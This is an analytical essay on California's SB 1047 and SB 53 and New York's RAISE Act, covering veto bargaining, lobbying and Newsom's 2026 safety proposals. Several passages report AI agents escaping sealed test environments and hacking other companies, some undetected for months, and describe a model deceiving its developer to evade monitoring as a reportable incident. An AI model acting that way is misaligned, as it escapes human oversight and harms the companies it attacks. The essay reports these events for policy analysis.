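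| Dangerous models | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; developer explains a risky release | No ban; developer summarises its risk assessments |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent threats | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent threats |
| Theft of a model | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
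| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers covered | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle safety risks |
| Changing the size threshold | A state agency updates it | The Attorney General updates it | A state department advises the legislature |

The law also revives CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047, but only as a plan. A 14-member consortium must deliver the plan by January 2027, if legislators fund the work.

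Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. SB 1047 would have allowed far larger penalties, but only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a company can owe up to $1 million for failing to publish its framework, even if no harm or threat results.

SB 53 penalises a company for failing to publish or report, making false statements or breaking its own framework, not for deaths. The San Francisco Public Press's price of $20,000 per life, calculated by dividing $1 million by 50 victims, is therefore misleading. Senator Scott Wiener's office says the bill creates no new liability for harm done by AI.

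### What legislators dropped

For the September hearing, the committee's staff wrote a second analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It lists 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill since July "to address opposition concerns", including changes to the audits, lower fines and the removal of contractors from whistleblower protection. Legislators had also tightened one provision by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 victims to 50.

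The loss of the audits matters most, because they were the main way to check on companies that write their own rules under the law. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the bill as now relying more on trust. A large developer must still disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it can report using none.

The final law narrowed the July bill's rule on reporting thefts of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The July bill gave developers 15 days to tell the state about a theft even if nobody had been hurt, but the law requires a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A report is therefore due only after harm that an early warning might have prevented. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a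 model could train its safeguards away.

In a later article, the San Francisco Public Press called the law "an exercise in post-disaster documentation", which is a slight exaggeration. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident that companies must report require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The confidential summaries on internal use could also give the state some warning.

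Journalists at the San Francisco Public Press also compared SB 53 with whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways, and correctly found that it protects fewer workers. The statute can protect workers before anyone is hurt, although the journalists concluded that it applies only after harm has occurred. It covers a safety employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The danger must be on the scale of 50 victims or $1 billion, so a warning about a smaller one falls outside this protection.

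### Who asked for the changes

Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic gave technical help and that Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group. These statements don't show who wanted which changes.

Only two of the changes have a fairly clear origin. Bauer-Kahan questioned the figure of 100 victims in a public hearing before legislators halved it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another sponsor of the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about whistleblowers who might expose trade secrets or cause bad publicity. Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for removing the audits, cutting the fines or exempting thefts that hurt no one.

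The San Francisco Public Press asked for the legislature's records. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and organisations had sent to other committees, but no direct communication with Wiener or his staff. The committee relied on an exemption in the state's Legislative Open Records Act that allows legislators to withhold such correspondence but does not require them to. Wiener said he could not recall many details, and his staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions".

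The published letters show what opponents wanted, but they don't prove that an objection caused a change in the bill. For example, legislators kept a rule requiring companies to explain what they redact from published documents, even though the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected to it.

Two of the changes look like ones a governor might want. Under the July bill, the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately, would have received incident reports and updated the definition of a large developer. The final bill gave the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and the review of definitions to the Department of Technology, both part of Newsom's administration. But cost could also explain the changes. The Attorney General's department had told legislators that it would need eight more staff and about $2 million a year, which it could not absorb.

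### How the industry lined up

Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The company had been more cautious about SB 1047. Anthropic seems to have endorsed SB 53 after the last amendments, since it is missing from the Senate's list of supporters as of 9 September but appears in the Assembly committee's analysis for 11 September.

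OpenAI and Meta were among the bill's most vocal opponents, GovTech reported. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking the state to treat companies that complied with federal or international rules as complying with its own. It got part of what it asked for, because the Office of Emergency Services may accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting. After the signing, Meta called the law "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased with the path towards harmonisation with federal rules. Google took no public position.

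Trade groups remained opposed. The Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which count some of these developers as members, urged Newsom to veto the bill, Lima-Strong reports. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also criticised it for regulating how companies develop AI. Still, the Senate's final list names only eight opponents, while 165 companies and organisations had registered against SB 1047. The two counts may use different methods, but the difference is very large.

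### Which of Newsom's objections mattered?

SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047. In one respect, its revenue test widens the gap that Newsom complained about, since a company with $400 million in revenue could train an enormous model without having to publish a safety framework or its risk assessments. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and publish a basic report with details such as the model's release date and languages. A small specialised model remains outside the law. Legislators acknowledged in the bill's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

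Newsom's second objection in 2024 also applies to SB 53, which does not distinguish between high-risk and ordinary uses. Newsom signed the bill even though the Chamber of Progress repeated both objections in 2025. The group warned that a threshold based on computing costs could miss dangerous smaller models, and proposed looking at capabilities and uses instead.

SB 53 is also harder to update than SB 1047. In his veto message, Newsom had asked for rules that could keep pace with the technology, and the Working Group wanted a way to change both the thresholds and what they measure. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise its computing threshold every year. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can recommend a different measure, but legislators must pass another bill before anything changes.

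The focus on size is therefore very unlikely to have decided the 2024 veto. Newsom's defenders could reasonably reply that he minded it only because SB 1047 based heavy duties on size, and that a disclosure law does less damage if it draws the line badly. But that would mean his real objection was to how heavy the duties were. The reply also fits poorly with his warning about a "false sense of security", which a law without audits could create just as easily.

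Newsom's demand for evidence is a better explanation. By June 2025 he had a report from his own experts, who found "growing evidence" of risks from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. SB 53 is largely a way of collecting more evidence, and Woodside called it "evidence-generating policy". But SB 53 was both better grounded in evidence and much less demanding than the bill he had vetoed, so we can't tell from his signature which difference he cared about.

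### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the text had changed enough for Newsom to accept it. On the earlier 0-to-10 scale, a governor whose limit is 6 vetoes a bill at 8 and signs one at 5, even if nothing else has changed. SB 53 has no ban on release, no shutdown rule and no audits, and its penalties are far smaller than the vetoed bill's. These changes are probably most of the reason Newsom signed, but they don't explain why legislators sent him a milder bill.

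The politics had also changed, which could have raised his limit. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California blames the federal government for failing to enact a comprehensive AI policy. Newsom's signing message, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, also cites "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". There was no such framework in 2024 either, but the prospect of one had changed. In 2024 Newsom could point to a federal institute drafting safety guidance, while in 2025 politicians in Washington were trying to block state AI laws.

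Anthropic's endorsement helped Newsom answer the charge that he was harming the industry. It is a weak alternative to the first explanation, though, because Anthropic endorsed the bill after legislators had softened it. The industry was also divided in 2024, when Musk supported SB 1047. The Working Group may have mattered more. Wiener based SB 53 on the group's report, which Newsom had commissioned, so a second veto would have made Newsom look foolish. The group's three leaders also praised the bill in his press release.

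The remaining possibility is that legislators wrote a bill they knew the governor would accept, a case of anticipated reaction. Wiener waited for the report before adding the main duties to his bill. By Wiener's account, Newsom's office had not engaged with him in 2024. It joined the discussions in 2025, and Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". If Newsom's staff told him what they would accept, this was closer to bargaining before passage than to guesswork, but the threat of a veto would have influenced the bill either way.

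The votes support this reading. Wiener did not obviously need the September cuts to pass his bill, since both chambers had passed the much stricter SB 1047 a year earlier. No legislator had voted against SB 53 before 29 August, although only one committee had voted on it with the July duties included. The appropriations committee could have killed the bill in secret, but by the time legislators made the cuts on 5 September, it had already released the bill and Newsom was the main remaining obstacle.

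The Working Group's recommendation of third-party assessment fits this account poorly. If its report reflected the most that Newsom would accept, legislators had no need to drop the audits. Either he would accept less than the report suggested, or companies persuaded legislators directly. Newsom later signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to a press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. By then he evidently did not object to outside checks in principle, but he may have disliked compulsory audits in 2025.

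Wiener could also have given way to companies because he expected them to lobby Newsom for a veto. Both accounts would then be partly true, since the companies asked for the cuts and got them because Newsom could veto the bill.

The withheld correspondence could settle much of this. A message from Newsom's office before 5 September asking Wiener to remove the audits would be strong evidence that the governor shaped the bill. If the office was content with the July version and only companies asked for the change, lobbying in the legislature would explain more of it. If Newsom's staff accepted the final text before Anthropic endorsed it, the endorsement cannot have persuaded him. He had no chance to sign a bill like SB 1047 in 2025, but his staff's private advice on the two bills might show whether he would have.

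## What did Hochul change in the RAISE Act?

Hochul replaced the whole text of the RAISE Act with California's SB 53, then accepted a few additions that made New York's version somewhat stricter. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, omits the ban legislators had passed on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm.

### The bill that passed in June

Alex Bores, an Assembly member from Manhattan, and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn, sponsored the bill. Bores, who has a master's degree in machine learning and used to work at the data company Palantir, said AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of promises they made to the White House in 2023 and had released models without publishing safety information. He told Transformer in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that companies that need to raise money or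 hit quarterly targets are tempted to take shortcuts on their safety plans, and that he wanted the law to be a "countervailing force".

The bill resembled SB 1047 without the shutdown rule, the audits or the new state board. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model that did something criminal with no meaningful human intervention.

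Before releasing a model, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked. A company could not meet that standard by publishing a weak plan and following it, as it can under SB 53. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and ask a court to stop a violation.

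Both chambers passed the bill on 12 June 2025, the Senate almost unanimously, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Trade groups, including NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, had unsuccessfully lobbied legislators against it, Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Of the 79 letters legislators received about the bill, 73 supported it, the San Francisco Public Press found.

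### Six months of waiting

Almost six months then passed before Hochul requested the bill, and during that time NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked her to veto it. In October, insiders told Transformer that they thought a veto was unlikely, especially now that California had passed SB 53. They were more worried that Hochul would weaken the bill.

The delay also let Hochul weaken the RAISE Act by copying from California's SB 53. When New York's legislators voted on the RAISE Act in June, Wiener had not yet added requirements for safety plans and incident reports to SB 53. By December, SB 53 was law, and the largest developers would have to follow it from January. In June, Hochul could have vetoed the RAISE Act or drafted her own changes, but she would have had no Californian law to copy.

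### The redline of 9 December

Hochul called for the bill on Monday 8 December and sent legislators her redline the next day. In *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the journalist Issie Lapowsky cited two anonymous sources who had reviewed the redline and said it replaced every line of the bill with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes. A Bloomberg Government reporter also saw the document and confirmed the resemblance in *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025).

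Hochul's version dropped the release ban and the requirement for adequate safeguards. It turned the safety "protocol" into a "framework" describing a company's general approach, according to David Dayen of The American Prospect. It gave developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most incidents, and cut the penalties to $1 million for any violation.

The redline also replaced the bill's threshold for computing costs with SB 53's revenue threshold, so most duties would fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies that train powerful models with investors' money before they have much to sell would therefore be exempt from most duties. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, which is thought to be doing very large training runs without any revenue.

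Hochul also removed a clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it gains similar abilities at a much lower cost. Under the passed bill, a model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. One of Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's office "just let China off the hook" by deleting the clause, because it would have covered Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

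The text of the bill makes that doubtful. Its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that made only distilled models, at $6 million each, would have had to train 17 before the bill applied. The clause would mostly have affected smaller models from companies already spending heavily, and whether that included DeepSeek depends on its total spending.

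### From stalemate to signature

Legislative leaders refused to accept a straight copy of SB 53. The sponsors had wanted a stronger law than California's from the start. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* cited three people who knew about the negotiations, who said that neither side would move and that a veto looked likely if the redline was Hochul's final offer.

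Bores, Gounardes and Hochul reached a deal within days. Bores said they had negotiated it that week, Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December, with SB 53 as the basis for the promised amendments. The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations, and secured a new state office that was in neither their bill nor SB 53.

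| Subject | Bill as passed | Hochul's redline | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the redline |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Release banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if someone may be about to die | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
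| What triggers a report | Critical harm, or an event such as a theft that shows an increased risk of it | SB 53's definition, which mostly requires actual harm | SB 53's definition, but a reasonable belief that an incident has happened is enough |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Distilled models | Frontier models if the computing cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
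| New state office | None | None reported | An office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules |

The final law is stricter than the passed bill in a few places because it follows California's SB 53, which was stricter there. It counts a risk as catastrophic if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury, while the passed bill required 100. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries about the models they use internally.

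### How Hochul explained the changes

In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The criticism was partly fair, because the bill never defined an "unreasonable" risk or an "appropriate" safeguard. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read "reasonable", but added that many laws have this problem.

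Vagueness doesn't explain most of Hochul's changes. A limit of $100 million in computing costs is about as specific as a limit of $500 million in revenue, and the 72-hour deadline and $10 million penalty weren't vague either. If vagueness had been her main concern, she could have asked legislators to define "unreasonable risk" instead of dropping the ban.

Hochul's memorandum is also unreliable evidence of which side wanted which provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a passage that lists the 72-hour deadline among the "clarifications" she had agreed on with legislators. The legislators' bill already had one, and her redline would have removed it.

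Hochul gave a better explanation in her press release, which praised the law for "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". A wish for uniform rules would explain why she copied SB 53 almost word for word, including the parts that were stricter than New York's bill. It also fits what Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press in January, that Hochul's office insisted on following SB 53 and the sponsors could not talk her staff out of it.

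### Why the definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline

The sponsors won back the 72-hour reporting deadline, but the events a company must report within that time are now quite different. Under the passed bill, a developer had to report a theft of model weights, a critical failure of its safety controls, unauthorised use of a model, or a model acting on its own without a user's request. Such an event counted if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody was hurt.

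The final law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes its four kinds of critical safety incident from SB 53. A theft of weights or a loss of control therefore counts only if it causes death or injury. Only one kind, a model deceiving its developers, can count before any harm occurs.

Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights on 1 March and use them in an attack that injures people on 1 June. If the theft clearly raised the risk of critical harm, the passed bill would have required the developer to tell the state within 72 hours of discovering it, probably in early March. Under the final law, the developer would not have to report anything until June. New York would hear about the incident up to 12 days sooner than California, but three months later than under the passed bill. If the thieves never hurt anyone, the state might never hear about the theft.

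Billy Richling, Gounardes's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had written the rule on stolen weights to close a loophole in California's law. The sponsors nevertheless accepted the loophole in December.

By September 2026, several developers had reported AI agents that broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The bill the legislature passed would probably have required developers to report these breakouts, since they involve both failed controls and a model acting on its own. Under the final law, a breakout that injures nobody and falls short of a catastrophe is reportable only under the deception rule. A company could argue that its model deceived nobody, or that the episode was part of a test.

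As in California, the deception rule and the summaries on internal use could still give the state some warning. But a regulator who wants to prevent a disaster would learn more from prompt reports of thefts and failed controls than from injury reports filed on a shorter deadline.

### The second law

Gounardes introduced the amending bill on 8 January 2026. The Senate passed it on 28 January, by 58 votes to 1 according to AI Law Wiki, and the Assembly followed on 11 March. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the bill reached Hochul on 20 March and she signed it on 27 March as Chapter 96 of the year's laws. The amendment repeals the original article in full and postpones the law's effective date to 1 January 2027, the date given in the state's official code, New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

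The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it, and legislators had meant to finish amending it by then. Richling had written in January that if they missed that date, "we are not doing our jobs correctly". They missed it by eight days, so, going by the wording of the two laws, the original RAISE Act was in force in New York from 19 to 27 March, including the release ban that Hochul had insisted on removing.

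The state spent much of 2026 preparing for the law. The office that legislators won in the negotiations is now called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, on 21 September. DIGIT opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

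### How far does New York go beyond California?

Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country" in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. Bores said they had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Their press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), lists the differences from SB 53: a dedicated office paid for by developers, the shorter deadline, reports based on reasonable belief, higher fines for repeat violations, and safety plans that explain "in detail" how a company handles its risks.

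The San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions New York took from SB 53 match California's text by about 95 per cent, and called the two laws nearly indistinguishable in their effect. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, by the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025), also concludes that New York's law goes no further in substance than California's.

A large developer that complies with SB 53 will have to do little more under the RAISE Act than report incidents sooner, add some detail to its safety framework, register, and pay its share of DIGIT's costs. The higher fine of $3 million is still small for these companies, at 0.6 per cent of the revenue of the smallest one that would have to pay it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from large ones. The act also doesn't mention the court orders allowed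 by the bill the legislature passed.

A 95 per cent match can still be misleading if the remaining 5 per cent lets the state write new rules. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's office, DIGIT, may adopt regulations to implement the law "as needed", a broad power that California's agency lacks. The statute also lets DIGIT consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". DIGIT might use this to require developers to report stolen weights before anyone is hurt, which would restore part of what legislators gave up. Developers could challenge such a rule by arguing that legislators deliberately chose a narrower definition.

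Gounardes doesn't seem to be relying on this power. In May 2026 he introduced a bill that would require the office to set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. That would bring back much of the passed bill's approach. The new bill was in committee that month, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026).

How far New York goes beyond California therefore depends mainly on what DIGIT does. DIGIT answers to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints. Under the passed bill, developers would have sent their incident reports to the separately elected attorney general and a state emergency agency. DIGIT was one of the sponsors' biggest gains, but it also gave the governor's administration more control over the law. Hochul has shown some interest in going further. When she announced Gilman's appointment, with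 both sponsors beside her, she said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI, Spangler reported.

### Was her veto threat credible?

Hochul never publicly threatened a veto, but her redline implied one. Lapowsky's sources described the message as "Take it or leave it." Legislators rejected the redline and she then made a better offer, so her first position was evidently not final.

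SB 53 helps explain why. Suppose that SB 53 is a 5 on the earlier 0-to-10 scale and the RAISE Act as passed is an 8. Without California's law, a veto would have left developers at 0. But the largest ones would have to follow SB 53 from January whatever New York did, so a veto would have left them at about 5. The redline was also at about 5. One of Lapowsky's sources also saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto".

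This made the redline a weak ultimatum. If legislators refused it and Hochul vetoed the bill, they would lose little beyond having a second state enforce California's rules. Hochul would have to explain vetoing a bill that 84 per cent of New Yorkers supported in a poll Transformer cites, just after Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

Suppose also that Hochul wanted nothing stricter than SB 53, and that a veto would do her political damage of c. She would then sign any bill up to 5 + c. If c were zero, she would have had no reason to go above 5. The final law is slightly above 5, which suggests that a veto would have done her some damage. If c had been 3 or more, she would have signed the passed bill at 8 rather than veto it, and legislators who knew this could have kept the release ban. They gave it up, so they presumably thought she might veto.

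Hochul's concessions are weaker evidence than they look. She may have opened with an extreme offer because she expected to give ground, as negotiators often do. Some of the concessions also mattered little. The 72-hour deadline is much less of a burden now that most of the events it used to cover no longer count, and developers will pay for the new office. She held firm on the release ban, the revenue test and the definition of an incident, which mattered more. Her veto threat seems to have been credible enough to win the main changes, but not to make legislators accept a plain copy of SB 53.

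### Did the industry dictate the redline?

Bores blamed the rewrite on pressure from large technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. There is good evidence that the industry influenced Hochul. AI companies and start-ups had urged her to follow SB 53, and Axios reported that lobbyists had negotiated changes, arguing that state laws should be uniform. Julie Samuels, who runs the New York trade group Tech:NYC, made the same argument publicly during the negotiations.

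But Hochul seems to have gone further than Tech:NYC asked. According to Lapowsky's sources, the group had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and Hochul ignored those preferences in her redline. If that is true, she did not simply copy the local industry's demands. A governor who wanted a single standard for both states would have had reason to take all of SB 53, including the parts Tech:NYC liked less.

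The claim comes from anonymous people who opposed the redline and had an interest in making it look extreme, and Tech:NYC declined to comment on it. Tech:NYC also didn't speak for everyone lobbying Hochul. National developers and investors may have cared more about having one set of rules than about the wording of particular clauses, and she could have been following them. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that after the signing, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed having similar laws in two large states. Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul for bringing the act largely into line with California's.

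The industry had not agreed on what it wanted. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress had asked for a veto, but they got a law that creates a new regulator, which any of their members that are large frontier developers will have to pay for. Companies that wanted a copy of California's SB 53 got most of it. Hochul may have preferred California's law for her own reasons, or she may have given in to the part of the industry that wanted it. The record fits both explanations about equally well, and the text of the redline would look the same in either case.

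## Did ambition for office move the governors?

California limits its governors to two terms, so Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and many commentators expect him to run for president in 2028. New York has no such limit, and Hochul ran for re-election in November 2026. Both had an election to consider when they decided whether to sign AI safety bills.

The political scientist Joseph Schlesinger named these two situations in *Ambition and Politics* (1966). A politician with progressive ambition wants a higher office, and one with static ambition wants to keep the current one. Schlesinger argued that politicians use their present office to help them win the one they want next. On this theory, Newsom was trying to please the people who choose presidents, and Hochul was trying to please the people who choose governors of New York.

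### Whose favour does an ambitious governor need?

The theory predicts nothing about a particular AI bill until we say whose favour the governor needs. A presidential candidate needs votes, money from donors and support from party leaders. In 2024, most of the large AI companies, prominent investors and several Democrats in Congress wanted Newsom to veto SB 1047, while most voters favoured the bill. Anyone who says that Newsom vetoed it because he wanted to be president is also assuming that he cared more about donors or party leaders than about voters.

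In the earlier model of veto bargaining, ambition affects a governor's decision by changing c, how much a veto hurts the governor politically. Donors and voters can push c in opposite directions, so ambition may make a veto more or less likely.

| Whose favour Newsom wanted | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 | Stricter rules in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies and investors | Veto | Sign, if the bill is mild | Propose only what the companies accept |
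| Party leaders | Veto | Sign, to oppose Trump | Propose them |
| Voters | Sign | Sign | Propose them |
| What he did | Vetoed | Signed | Proposed them |

The row for party leaders fits all three decisions, but this is weak evidence. Three decisions is a small sample, and the three groups clearly disagreed only in 2024. It is also easy to work out what party leaders must have wanted once we know what Newsom did, and ambition can explain any decision if we choose the audience afterwards.

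### Newsom's prospects in 2024 and 2025

Some commentators suspected in 2024 that Newsom was protecting a future campaign. KQED reported speculation that he might not want to make enemies of people profiting from AI. The same article noted that his presidential ambitions were "presumably on hold for the foreseeable future". At the time, Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee and the election was five weeks away. On 10 September, the day after SB 1047 reached him, Newsom was in Philadelphia, speaking to reporters after Harris's debate with Donald Trump.

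After the veto, Newsom's first realistic chance at the presidency would come in 2028 if Harris lost, or in 2032 if she won, since she would presumably run again. Few voters remember the veto of a technical bill for four years. Investors who had spent months fighting the bill were more likely to remember it, and Newsom would need their goodwill in the meantime. So if ambition did influence the veto, he was probably thinking of donors or party leaders.

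He may also have been thinking of Harris's campaign. KQED reported that both she and Trump were courting Silicon Valley's most powerful figures. Many of them hated the bill, so a Democratic governor's signature could have made it harder for her to win their support. Helping her would have been party loyalty as much as ambition, though a loyal governor can expect something in return.

The political scientist Thad Kousser gave KQED a more flattering version of the ambition theory. He said a politician at Newsom's level has to ask "How will I be judged today, tomorrow, in 5 or 10 years". But that concern also gave Newsom a reason to sign. If AI caused serious harm after he had vetoed a safety bill, opponents would bring up the veto for the rest of his career. Journalists were already bringing it up two years later. When he ordered new work on AI safety in September 2026, one headline ended "After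 Rejecting Tougher Law".

Ambition therefore adds little to the existing explanations of the 2024 veto, which are Newsom's distrust of rules that might slow the industry and the warnings he was hearing about this bill.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 in September 2025 doesn't show whether ambition moved him. Ambition had become a more plausible motive by then, because Harris had lost and the 2028 nomination was open, but nearly every group he might have wanted to please favored signing. Voters wanted rules, Anthropic had endorsed the bill, and politicians in Washington were trying to block state AI laws, so signing one was a way to oppose Trump. A governor with no ambition for higher office would also have signed the bill if he found it mild enough.

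Ambition may explain how Newsom talked about the law afterwards. In January 2026 he called SB 53 "a template for the nation", which is what a presidential candidate would want voters to hear. But the claim was also largely true, since Hochul had agreed a month earlier to base New York's law on SB 53.

### Newsom's turn in 2026

The strongest test of the ambition theory came in 2026, when Newsom's expected campaign was closer and he began asking for much stricter rules than those he had signed.

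As late as the second week of September, Newsom was still signing laws that let companies choose whether to use outside checkers. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story, this was true of both SB 813, the law on independent risk assessments, and AB 1405, which created a state register of AI auditors.

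By then, reports of OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaping their test environments and hacking other companies had alarmed the public. An Anthropic researcher then resigned, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed with him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and several of its other leaders endorsed the idea. Lost Coast Outpost reported that Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

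Newsom issued his order on 18 September, about a week after signing the two laws. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the incidents as its main reason. It cites apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and agents that had hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". It told the Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on whether four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

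- Large frontier developers would have to let independent organisations work inside their laboratories to audit and evaluate them.
- Independent organisations would have to verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", a way to shut them down, and an independent organisation would keep checking that it worked.
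- Companies would have to report a range of incidents in which they lost control of a model, including the kind they had recently disclosed.

The order imposed nothing on the companies. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reported that the order did not require a shutoff yet. But two of the four ideas, outside audits and a shutdown capability, came from SB 1047. The fourth would address the main weakness in SB 53's reporting rule, which mostly applies only after somebody has been hurt.

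Newsom's administration published its answer on 18 November, an 85-page report titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. The accompanying press release, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the main recommendations.

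| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | Developer, within a legal duty to avoid unreasonable risk | Developer | State sets a baseline for all AI companies |
| Independent checks | Yearly audit | None | Testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its model down | No specific rule | Developer needs a verified plan, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
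| AI that designs its own successor | No specific rule | No specific rule | State gains the power to cap it |

The last row concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs the next model without human input. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), which summarises a release from Newsom's office, reports that one supporter, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, said the report included a ban on it. But a passage from the report, quoted in *Newsom* on the campaign site AI Special Session, is more cautious: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The state would hold that power in reserve until automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe.

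The recommendations still go further than SB 1047 in some respects. The bill would have let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a dangerous violation, while the report recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown itself. The statewide baseline also addresses Newsom's 2024 complaint that the bill covered only the largest models.

Newsom could not enact any of this alone. The day before his September order, he had suggested calling a special session of the legislature, outside its normal calendar. After the report came out, AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged him to call one. "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," he told the Sacramento Press Club on 23 November, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Three days later, Focal News reported that legislative leaders had not publicly committed to a session.

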